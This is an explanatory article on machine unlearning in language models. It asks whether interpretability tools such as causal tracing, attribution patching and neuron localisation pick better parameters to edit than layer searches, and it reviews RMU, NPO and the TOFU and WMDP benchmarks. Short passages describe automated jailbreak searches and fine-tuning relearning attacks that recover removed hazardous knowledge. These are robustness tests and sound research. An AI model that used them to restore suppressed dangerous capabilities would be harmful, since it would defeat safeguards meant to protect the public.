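# Using mechanistic interpretability to choose which parameters to edit when a language model is made to forget

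## What is chosen when a model is made to forget, and how is the choice usually made?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses some chosen knowledge, without training it again from scratch. With large language models, the usual motives are privacy, copyright and safety. A model may have memorised a private person's address or long passages of a novel, or it may contain more information about engineering viruses than its developer wants to make public. Part of the demand comes from law. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's data protection regulation and its Californian counterpart, which require companies to delete a person's data on request. Retraining without the offending documents would remove the knowledge, but a full training run is too expensive to repeat for every request. Developers instead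 train the finished model a little further, hoping to damage the unwanted knowledge and leave the rest intact.

A typical language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and someone has to choose which of them the extra training may change. The chosen weights form the editable set, and the rest stay frozen. So far, people have mostly chosen by trying several settings and keeping the one that scored best. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, suggests instead finding where the knowledge is stored, which researchers call localisation, and editing the weights there. Experiments can settle whether this works better than trial and error, or even than picking weights at random, but interpreting them requires some technical background.

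### The parts of a model that an edit can touch

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector for each token position. In OLMo-7B, an open model that comes up again below, that vector has 4,096 entries. It passes through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in OLMo-7B, and each block adds something to it. Because blocks add to the vector and never overwrite it, researchers call the running total the residual stream. Writing $h_\ell(t)$ for the vector at token position $t$ after block $\ell$,

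$$h_\ell(t) = h_{\ell-1}(t) + a_\ell(t) + m_\ell(t).$$

The term $a_\ell$ comes from the attention layer, which copies information from earlier tokens. The term $m_\ell$ comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately and which many researchers think holds much of a model's factual knowledge. After the last block, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

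An MLP layer consists mainly of two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into a list of activations $k_1, k_2, \dots$, one per neuron. The second holds one value vector $v_i$ for each neuron. The layer adds the weighted sum $m_\ell = \sum_i k_i v_i$ to the stream, so a neuron that fires strongly contributes a large multiple of its value vector. In the classic design, a block's attention matrices hold about $4d^2$ weights and its MLP matrices about $8d^2$, where $d$ is the length of the stream vector, so the MLP holds about two thirds of the block's weights.

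An editable set can be coarse (whole blocks, which papers usually call layers) or fine (the MLP weights of a few blocks, single neurons, or even single weights). Either way, a change in block 5 alters the input to blocks 6 to 31, so it can impair knowledge stored in blocks that were not edited.

### What to forget, what to keep, and how to tell

Every unlearning run needs a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. In the idealized version of the problem that Zhang and colleagues set out, the original training data splits exactly into these two sets, and the ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had trained on the retain set alone. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything has forgotten the forget set but is useless, so researchers always measure both forgetting and retained performance.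 The retain-forget trade-off is how much retained performance the model loses for a given amount of forgetting.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). Because these people appear nowhere else, researchers can train a comparison model without the forgotten authors and measure how far the unlearned model differs from it. Three other question sets check for damage at increasing distance from the forgotten material: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning. However, its artificiality matters for localisation. The model learns the invented biographies during brief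 fine-tuning (five passes over the data in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), for example), and may not store them in the same place as facts it learned over months of pretraining.

The standard test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had specialists write its multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 4,157 questions in one version and 3,668 in its conference abstract. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of hazardous knowledge and leave out the truly sensitive material. Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25% on average. Nobody can list the training documents responsible for the dangerous knowledge, so the forget set is a stand-in made of biology papers from the PubMed database and passages from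 the code site GitHub. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Researchers usually use MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to measure what the model still knows.

The third benchmark, CounterFact, is older and had a different purpose. Meng, Bau and colleagues built it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test methods that rewrite a single fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes it as 21,919 records, each containing a subject, a relation, the correct object and a false object to replace it. Each record also has a paraphrase of the prompt, to test whether the edit carries over to new wording, and "neighbourhood" prompts, to test whether the edit changes answers about other subjects. Meng and colleagues chose subjects that are close to the edited one inside the model, which an edit is most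 likely to affect by mistake.

Maini and colleagues warn that an unlearning algorithm may change the model's output only around the questions it trained on, so that the same question in other words would still get the old answer. Fine-tuning also inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model saw, so a drop in that probability may mean little. Their truth ratio avoids this problem by dividing the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one, each adjusted for length. A low ratio means that the model still prefers the correct answer, even if it rarely produces the original wording.

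The choice of data can matter more than the choice of weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. General capabilities fell by 37.9% when the forget set was excerpts from the books, but by 1.3% when it was synthetic textbook chapters about them, with the same method and the same layers edited. Any comparison of editable sets therefore has to hold the data fixed to isolate the effect of the weights chosen.

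### Gradient ascent and its repairs

Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction loss by gradient descent: compute how the loss changes with each weight, then move every weight a small step downhill. The oldest recipe for language-model unlearning runs this backwards on the forget set. Writing $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, gradient ascent minimises

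$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)].$$

Gradient ascent minimizes a quantity that has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show in a toy classifier that once the model stops predicting an example's label, the gradient from that example stays roughly full size and keeps moving the weights at a constant rate. On TOFU, gradient ascent alone briefly improved forgetting, but then both forgetting and general usefulness dropped and the model wrote gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

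Gradient difference adds the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GD} = \mathcal{L}_{GA} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)].$$

This helps, but the runaway term remains, and *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* attributes a significant loss of usefulness on TOFU in both models tested to that term.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' own fix. They borrowed it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and kept only the worse half. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set response, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. With $\beta$ for a positive constant,

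$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log(1 + r^\beta)].$$

With the extra 1, the gradient is that of gradient ascent with each example multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1, so NPO starts out exactly like gradient ascent. As the model forgets an example, $r$ and the multiplier approach zero, so the example stops affecting the update. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. On TOFU, with a retain loss added, they got reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

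SimNPO drops the reference model. Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that comparison with the old model biases NPO and limits how well it forgets. Their loss looks at the average log-probability per answer token instead, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) still uses it. With $|y|$ for the number of answer tokens, $\sigma$ for the logistic function and $\gamma$ for a margin, it comes to

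$$\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

None of these losses has anything to say about which weights should move. Left alone, they move all of them.

### Restricting the update, and two baselines

To restrict the edit, multiply the step by a mask. If $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, one for each parameter, $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, a restricted step is

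$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)\big).$$

A binary mask assigns a one to each parameter that can be edited and a zero to each that stays fixed. Choosing layers 5 to 7 means putting ones on the weights of those layers, and choosing neurons or single weights makes the pattern finer. The loss, data and optimiser can stay the same when the mask changes, so an experiment can isolate the effect of which parameters are edited.

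A researcher who localises some knowledge, edits only there, and gets a good result needs two baselines to explain it. A random-subset control runs the same unlearning on a randomly chosen set of parameters of the same size. If it does as well, the location did not matter. A global update runs the same unlearning on all the parameters (a mask of all ones). If it does as well, there was no need to restrict the edit. A localised edit can beat the global update but only tie with the random one, because changing few weights limits the damage wherever those weights are. In that case, a paper that reports only the global comparison would wrongly credit the localisation for a benefit that came from editing few weights.

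Both baselines are easy to get wrong. A random subset of weights from the whole network differs in depth and type from a set of MLP weights in three early layers, so researchers should draw the random weights from comparable places or report how the two sets differ. Smaller sets may also need larger update steps to produce the same amount of forgetting, and a run that forgets less will look less harmful than one that forgets more. Researchers should therefore tune each condition separately and compare them at equal forgetting.

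Comparisons between published methods seldom isolate the effect of choosing which parameters to edit. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, score methods by averaging percentage forgetting and percentage retention. On Mistral-7B with the expert biosecurity forget set, Max Entropy, which fine-tunes the full model, scored 15.4, while a method that edits three layers scored 24.5. This gap is not evidence about the choice of parameters, mainly because the two methods minimise different losses, but also because their scores use different versions of MMLU.

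### RMU, step by step

The three-layer method in that comparison is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published along with WMDP. It is now the usual example of a restricted edit. During training, it works on the residual stream at an intermediate layer and does not use the model's answers.

It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one to edit, and a chosen layer $\ell$. It then draws a random vector $u$ of length one, which stays the same for the whole run. For each token $t$ of a forget example, the forget loss measures how far the edited copy's stream at layer $\ell$, written $M_{\text{upd}}(t)$, lies from a scaled-up version of that random vector:

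$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\lVert M_{\text{upd}}(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the example and $c$ sets how hard to push. The retain loss does the opposite for retain examples and penalises any departure from the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\lVert M_{\text{upd}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right].$$

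RMU minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ and changes only the MLP weights in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. After training, hazardous text produces a long, meaningless vector at layer $\ell$, and the later layers can make little use of it. The vector's direction hardly matters. An earlier version steered towards what a novice's representation might look like, but Li and colleagues found in further tests that the gain came from the vector's length, so they switched to a random target.

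Li and colleagues had fairly modest reasons for editing those particular weights. They chose MLPs on the premise that MLPs encode knowledge. They edited only three layers because this used less memory and was sufficient in practice, and they had no theoretical reason to expect knowledge of bioweapons to be in layers 5 to 7. Changing $\ell$ changes both where the loss applies and which weights may be edited, so a search over $\ell$ cannot separate the effects of these two choices.

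On Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but accuracy on the MMLU virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and on the computer security questions from 65% to 45%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was gone. They trained linear classifiers to pick out the right answers from the model's internal states, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaking text got hazardous answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got none from the unlearned version in 2,500. However, when they fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget corpus, its score recovered. They acknowledge that a three-layer edit may obscure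 knowledge more than it removes it. They add that a company serving a closed model can make unlearning the last training step and never expose the model to such fine-tuning.

That last experiment is a relearning test, which briefly trains the model further after unlearning to see whether the removed knowledge returns. It can reveal knowledge that probing and prompting missed. It is also relevant to localisation, because an edit that only blocks the route to a fact should be easier to undo than one that destroys the stored fact. However, training on the forget corpus could teach the material again, so stronger evidence that the knowledge survived is recovery that is faster than in a model that never knew the material, or recovery of facts that the relearning data leaves out. The result also depends on which examples are used for relearning. Fan and colleagues found NPO less resistant to relearning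 on the shortest forget examples than on randomly chosen ones, while SimNPO resisted both.

### How people find the layers

Choosing a layer by trial is older than language-model unlearning. In 2022 Meng and colleagues tuned their fine-tuning baselines by sweeping across the layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early open models, on a sample of 50 facts. Li and colleagues did much the same for RMU, searching $\ell$ from the third layer to the last. They settled on $\ell = 7$ for Zephyr-7B and the larger Mixtral, and $\ell = 15$ for Yi-34B. Counting the two preceding layers, $\ell = 7$ means layers 5 to 7, a setting that later work adopted. Zhu and colleagues use it for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on biosecurity, cybersecurity and Harry Potter, and search only over the retain weight $\alpha$, the push $c$ and the number of training steps.

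The SemEval-2025 workshop ran a competition on unlearning, using models that the organisers had fine-tuned to memorise invented stories, invented biographies with personal details such as phone numbers, and real documents from the training data. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, came fourth in both size classes with adaptive RMU. This variant, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines it, replaces the fixed push $c$ with a multiple of the length that the forget example's vector had in the original model. The change matters for any search over layers because stream vectors tend to grow as they pass up the network. A push that overwhelms an early layer may have little effect in a late one, so plain RMU can fail in late layers for reasons unrelated to where the knowledge is stored.

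Dosajh and Sanghi tried every run of three consecutive layers in the 16-layer OLMo-1B, from 0–2 to 13–15, and chose 12–14. For the 7B model they give 24–26. Half of their results look like this:

| Layers edited (OLMo-1B) | Task score | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 9–11 | 0.574 | 0.471 | 0.264 | 0.437 |
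| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 11–13 | 0.582 | 0.489 | 0.254 | 0.442 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |
| 13–15 | 0.538 | 0.747 | 0.258 | 0.515 |

The final score is the average of the task score, the membership score and MMLU. The task score combines forgetting and retention on the contest's own texts, and layers 5–7, the familiar setting, do best on it of all 14 triples. Layers 12–14 have the best final score because of their membership score, which is highest when an attacker who looks at the model's loss cannot tell whether a text was in its training data. That is a legitimate goal, but it is different from removing the content. MMLU doesn't help to choose between triples, because this small model scores near the 25% guessing level in every row.

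The result for layers 10–12 is a reason to doubt that the table shows where facts are stored. Their final score is 0.268, while the neighbouring triples, which each share two of those three layers, score 0.437 and 0.442. Perhaps the layers interact strongly, or perhaps scores vary a lot between runs. We can't tell which from one figure per triple.

The choice of layers 24–26 for the 7B model has even weaker support. Dosajh and Sanghi say they experimented only on the 1B model because they had limited computing power, so 24–26 looks like an extrapolation: it begins three quarters of the way up 32 layers, as 12–14 does in 16. The published scores for the 7B model are also inconsistent. The three parts, 0.387, 0.872 and 0.485, average 0.581, but the published final score is 0.376. If the error is in the membership score, 0.872, the true value would be about 0.26, and that score was the only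 evidence for editing late layers.

Dosajh and Sanghi suggest that their results differ from those of Li and colleagues because hazardous knowledge needs deep contextual understanding and responds to edits in early layers, while facts such as phone numbers respond to edits in late ones. This may be right, but the two studies also differ in the model, the variant of RMU, the retain set (contest texts in one, Wikitext in the other) and the measure used to choose the best layers. The facts in one study came from pretraining, while many of those in the other were deliberately memorised afterwards. Layer numbers are also hard to compare between the models, because layers 5 to 7 are nearly halfway up a 16-layer model but in the bottom quarter of a 32-layer one.

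Newer work gives little reason to expect one setting to work for every model and dataset. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, ran RMU on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored each by multiplying forgetting by retained MMLU accuracy, after correcting for guessing. On WMDP, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral-7B but changed by at most 0.01 for Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B. Adaptive RMU did slightly better on Llama but scored 0.00 on Mistral, the score given when retained accuracy falls to chance. The best retain weight $\alpha$ also changed substantially between models and datasets. When they used a different loss to remove toxic language from Llama3.1-8B, which layers they updated mattered nearly as much as how many, and groups of the same size gave very different results. This finding about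 layers may not hold for factual knowledge, which they argue is represented differently from toxicity.

### What the search costs, and what could replace it

Zhu and colleagues' published settings can be used to estimate roughly how many runs a search over layers would take. For RMU they try three values of $\alpha$, three of $c$ and two training lengths, and repeat each combination with four random seeds, which makes $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 = 72$ runs, all with the layers fixed at 5 to 7. A 32-layer model has 30 sets of three consecutive layers, so repeating the grid for each set would take $72 \times 30 = 2{,}160$ runs for one model and one forget set. Their main comparison covers two models and twelve forget sets. If each pairing gets the full grid, that comes to 1,728 RMU runs with the layers fixed, or 51,840 with a search over layers.

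Atil and colleagues say their fine-tuning runs took about an hour each on up to four graphics cards. At that rate, 2,160 runs would keep one such machine busy for 90 days. RMU runs of 50 or 100 steps should be quicker, but each also has to be scored on several benchmarks. Understandably, people search once, on a small model, or copy a setting from an earlier paper.

Consecutive triples are a tiny fraction of the possible choices. A model with 32 layers has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, over four billion sets of any size, and far too many sets of neurons to enumerate. Searching through many options also creates a statistical problem, because the best of two thousand noisy runs will look better than it is unless someone tests it again on fresh questions.

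A principled rule would have to take the model, the forget set and the retain set, and return a mask of good parameters to edit before anyone makes those runs, using much less compute than the search. Its ranking of candidate sets would have to match how well they perform after unlearning, including on models and topics not used to devise the rule. The set it picks would have to beat both a random set of the same size and the global update, under rephrased questions and after relearning. "Start three quarters of the way up" makes such a prediction, but Dosajh and Sanghi used it on a 7B model without testing other layers for comparison. Interpretability's best-known candidate is causal tracing, which restores parts of a disrupted computation to see which ones bring a fact back. More recent proposals replace the search with measurements taken before unlearning starts.

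## How does interpretability find where a model keeps a fact?

Most methods for locating facts start from an idea about what MLP layers do. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that each of these layers works like a memory with keys and values. The values are the value vectors $v_i$ in the layer's weighted sum. The keys are the rows of its first weight matrix, one per neuron, and they determine the activations $k_i$. Writing $w_i$ for the key, $x$ for the vector that enters the layer, and $f$ for a function that sets negative numbers to zero in the model they studied,

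$$m = \sum_i k_i v_i = \sum_i f(x\cdot w_i)\,v_i.$$

The product $x\cdot w_i$ is large when the input points in the same direction as the key, so a neuron fires when the text matches its key. If models stored each fact in a single neuron, an engineer could delete a fact by finding the neuron whose key matches its subject and changing that neuron's value vector.

To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled ten from each layer of a 16-layer model and collected the 25 passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more about meaning, such as passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues used the model's output matrix to turn each value vector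 into a ranking of possible next tokens, then checked whether the top token matched the word that followed the key's strongest example. It matched for close to 0% of neurons in layers 1 to 10, rising to 3.5% in higher layers, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance.

They also found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of each of its value vectors. So even if each neuron has a readable meaning, an answer usually comes from hundreds of them together, which is a problem for anyone who wants to delete a fact by editing one neuron.

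### Recalling a fact in two stages

A model should complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The model is a transformer that processes text from left to right, so its computation at the word "Needle" can't use the later words "is in the city of", which show that the prompt requires the tower's city rather than its height or architect.

On the usual account, the model recalls the fact in two stages. Early and middle MLP layers first add many attributes of the Space Needle to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Later components, mainly attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer), then extract the attribute needed to complete the prompt and copy it to the prompt's last token, where the model makes its prediction.

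In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a model on two versions of a prompt that led to different answers, and swapped vectors from one run into the other. Swaps at the subject's last token changed the answer mainly when made in earlier layers, and swaps at the prompt's last token mainly when made in later ones. This is what we would expect if the information moves from the subject's last token to the prompt's last token partway through the network. However, they studied models whose facts had already been rewritten with other researchers' methods, often in the early MLP layers, so early layers may have mattered partly because the edits were made there.

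The two stages also describe an average, and individual facts vary. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Many of the facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods usually target.

### Four ways to look for Seattle

Causal tracing, the method Hase and colleagues used, compares three runs of the model. In the Space Needle example, the first run uses the normal prompt, and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The second run adds random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" at the model's input, and the probability falls to 0.001. The third run uses the same noise but replaces one internal vector, at a chosen token and layer, with its copy from the normal run. The model then computes the later layers as usual. If the probability of "Seattle"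 rises again, the restored vector carried information that the model could use to produce it.

To compare facts, Hase and colleagues express the recovery as a share of the original drop:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

For instance, if restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be $0.499/0.922$, or about 0.54. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once (ten in the Space Needle example, and five in most of Hase and colleagues' experiments), so the method can only narrow the location to a group of layers.

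Causal tracing shows that restoring some activations is enough to bring the answer back, but it doesn't show that the model needs them, because other activations might do the same. When noise is added only to the subject, a vector could also bring back "Seattle" just by identifying the Space Needle, leaving later layers to supply the city. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) makes this criticism and concludes that causal methods seem to find the area related to the entity, not the whole fact. Finally, causal tracing restores activations, while unlearning changes weights. The activation at layer 10 depends on every layer below it, so restoring it doesn't by itself show that the weights of layer 10 hold the fact.

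Causal tracing is also slow. The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens, so testing each position in GPT-J takes $9 \times 28 = 252$ runs for a single fact. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It computes the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to each internal vector $v$ in the noised run, and assumes that the probability would keep changing at that rate all the way to the clean value:

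$$p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}} \approx (v_{\text{clean}} - v_{\text{noised}})\cdot\nabla_v\, p_{\text{noised}}.$$

One clean run, one noised run and one backward pass then give an estimate for every position. The estimate is poor where the true curve bends. For example, when "Seattle" has a probability of 0.001, even a fairly large change inside the model hardly moves that probability, so the gradient is tiny and the formula can miss a large effect. Researchers reduce this problem by measuring the answer's raw score before the model converts it into a probability. The method is still better for making a shortlist, which researchers can then check with real restorations, and it also has causal tracing's other limits.

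Path patching is a narrower test, which measures how one component affects another through a particular route. Suppose that the MLP in layer 6 seems important at the subject's last token. It might feed an attention head in layer 18 directly, or it might work by changing the layers in between. Because each block adds its output to the stream, the head's input is a sum, and a researcher can replace only the MLP's term with its clean value, leaving what every other component receives from the MLP unchanged. If "Seattle" recovers, the direct route matters. This can reveal the route that a fact takes on one prompt, but the number of possible routes grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and the model may use a different route when the question is reworded.

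Linear probes read the model's activations without changing them. A researcher collects the names of many landmarks, records the residual stream at the last token of each name after every layer, and trains a simple classifier for each layer to predict the landmark's city. If the classifier for layer 10 works on landmarks it was not trained on, the city can be read from the stream by that layer. But the model may never use this information, or may use a copy elsewhere. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because it may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

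### Does tracing predict the best layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues, who built the CounterFact benchmark, used causal tracing to design a way of rewriting facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the matrix of value vectors in one MLP layer. They averaged tracing results over many facts and chose layer 6 as the default for GPT-J. If $W$ is the matrix, the edit has the form

$$W' = W + a\,b^\top,$$

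where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. When the layer's activations are $k$, the edit adds $a$ to the output in proportion to $b\cdot k$. ROME chooses $b$ so that this number is large for the subject, using statistics on the activations of other subjects to limit side effects, and chooses $a$ to produce the new answer. MEMIT, a later method by the same group, can change many facts at once and spreads the edit over several layers.

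ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place. Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact. For each of the 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they measured the tracing effect at each layer and used ROME to replace the correct answer with a false one. They repeated the edit at nine layers, from the first to the last. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, was the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

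Facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to rewrite there, as they should be if tracing finds the best place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 ($-0.13$) and near zero at most layers. Hase and colleagues then used regression and found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

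Most of the 94.7% probably reflects how badly ROME does at the last layer, since it scored above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried. Success at those layers was so close to the maximum that tracing had little left to predict. But they also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, on tasks that included erasing or strengthening a fact as well as replacing it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came from an artificial task that closely copied the tracing procedure, in which the edited model had to produce the right answer from a noised subject.

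They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed, because information builds up gradually in the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also note that swapping a transformer's layers does serious damage, so it ought to matter where information enters.

The result undermines the use of causal tracing to choose a layer for changing an answer. It applies less directly to unlearning, because overriding a fact can leave the original in place. Even in the erasure experiments, an edit counted as successful if it made the correct answer less probable, and nobody retrained the models to see whether the answer came back. Later experiments therefore compare edits at the layers that look up a fact with edits at places chosen for their effect on the output. The result also affects the evidence for localisation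 itself, because researchers had often confirmed a location by showing that an edit there worked. If edits work almost everywhere, a successful edit is only weak evidence that the fact is stored at that location. Wang and Veitch (2025) address this question in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

### Testing the locating methods themselves

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested whether locating methods find the right neurons, regardless of how those neurons are used afterwards. For their first benchmark, INJ, they put information in known places in the model. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the model's value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorised the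 sentence. They then tested whether each locating method could identify the neurons they had used.

Chang and colleagues' second benchmark, DEL, used text that models had memorised in ordinary training, such as poems, licences and contact details. The neurons that store this text are not known, so the researchers switched off the neurons that a method picked and checked whether the model could still recite that text and the other memorised texts. Switching neurons off can change the model in fewer ways than training them can, so it is harder for a method to succeed if it picked the wrong neurons.

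They compared five methods. One scores each neuron by the size of its contribution to the residual stream. Integrated gradients, which other researchers had used to find "knowledge neurons", adds up the gradients as the neurons' activations rise from zero to their actual values. Zero-Out switches off neurons one at a time. Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning and learn a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while the model still recites the text. Hard Concrete pushes the mask values closer to zero or one. The results below are for Pythia-6.9B, the largest model they tested. They did not run Zero-Out on it.

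| Method | Hidden neurons found | Change in accuracy on the target text | Change in accuracy on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | −57.7% | −14.7% |
| Slimming | 39.9% | −48.7% | −11.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | −32.3% | −4.9% |
| Size of contribution | 7.9% | −26.8% | −8.1% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | −0.2% | −0.2% |

In the first column, 1% of the value vectors held the new sentence and each method could name 1% of the neurons. In the other two columns, Chang and colleagues switched off 0.5% of the neurons in each layer. Every method did much better than chance, so neurons differ in how much they matter to a given text. But even the best method missed about 60% of the neurons that held the new sentence when it could name only as many as there were.

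Integrated gradients seems to affect other texts the least of the methods in the table, but it also causes less forgetting than the pruning methods. This advantage disappears when the methods cause roughly equal forgetting. When Hard Concrete switched off only 0.1% of neurons, accuracy fell by 29.2% on the target and 3.8% on other texts, close to the result for integrated gradients with five times as many neurons.

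In GPT2-XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also made the model forget other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Perhaps Hard Concrete failed to separate related texts. Chang and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model uses the same neurons for several related texts, and note that quotations from different books often appear together on web pages. If the neurons are shared, better locating methods wouldn't solve the problem, because no set of neurons would belong to one address alone.

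INJ is also limited because its storage places were chosen at random, and ordinary training may store knowledge differently. Later experiments also plant knowledge in known places, but they test whether unlearning improves when it targets those places.

### The same fact in different words

So far the search has used one prompt per fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, asked whether the neurons stay the same when someone rewords the question. For each fact they located the important neurons separately for several wordings, then calculated a consistency score:

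$$C = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of neurons found for at least one wording}}.$$

A fact stored in a fixed set of neurons should have a consistency score near 1. Chen and colleagues used three methods to locate neurons, and 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B fell below their consistency threshold under all three, compared with 42% in the much smaller GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores were very low. In LLaMA3-8B, inconsistent facts averaged 0.03 and "consistent" ones only 0.16 to 0.19.

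Chen and colleagues conclude that, for most facts in this model, the neurons are tied to the query rather than to the fact, which they call query localization. They also found that suppressing the strongest attention scores for a query reduced the activity of that query's neurons but had little effect on the neurons for other wordings, so they think attention selects which neurons to use.

Inaccurate locating methods may explain some of this. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, which found only 12.8% of the hidden neurons in Chang and colleagues' Pythia-6.9B experiment. Two lists from a method that inaccurate might barely overlap even if the model stored the fact in a fixed place.

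The erasure experiments are therefore better evidence. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, the erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Both scores are low, but an inaccurate locator alone would not obviously produce such a large gap. When they erased every neuron found for any of the wordings, the score on other wordings rose to 0.40, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, more than doubled, and the score for preserving unrelated answers fell from 0.90 to 0.50.

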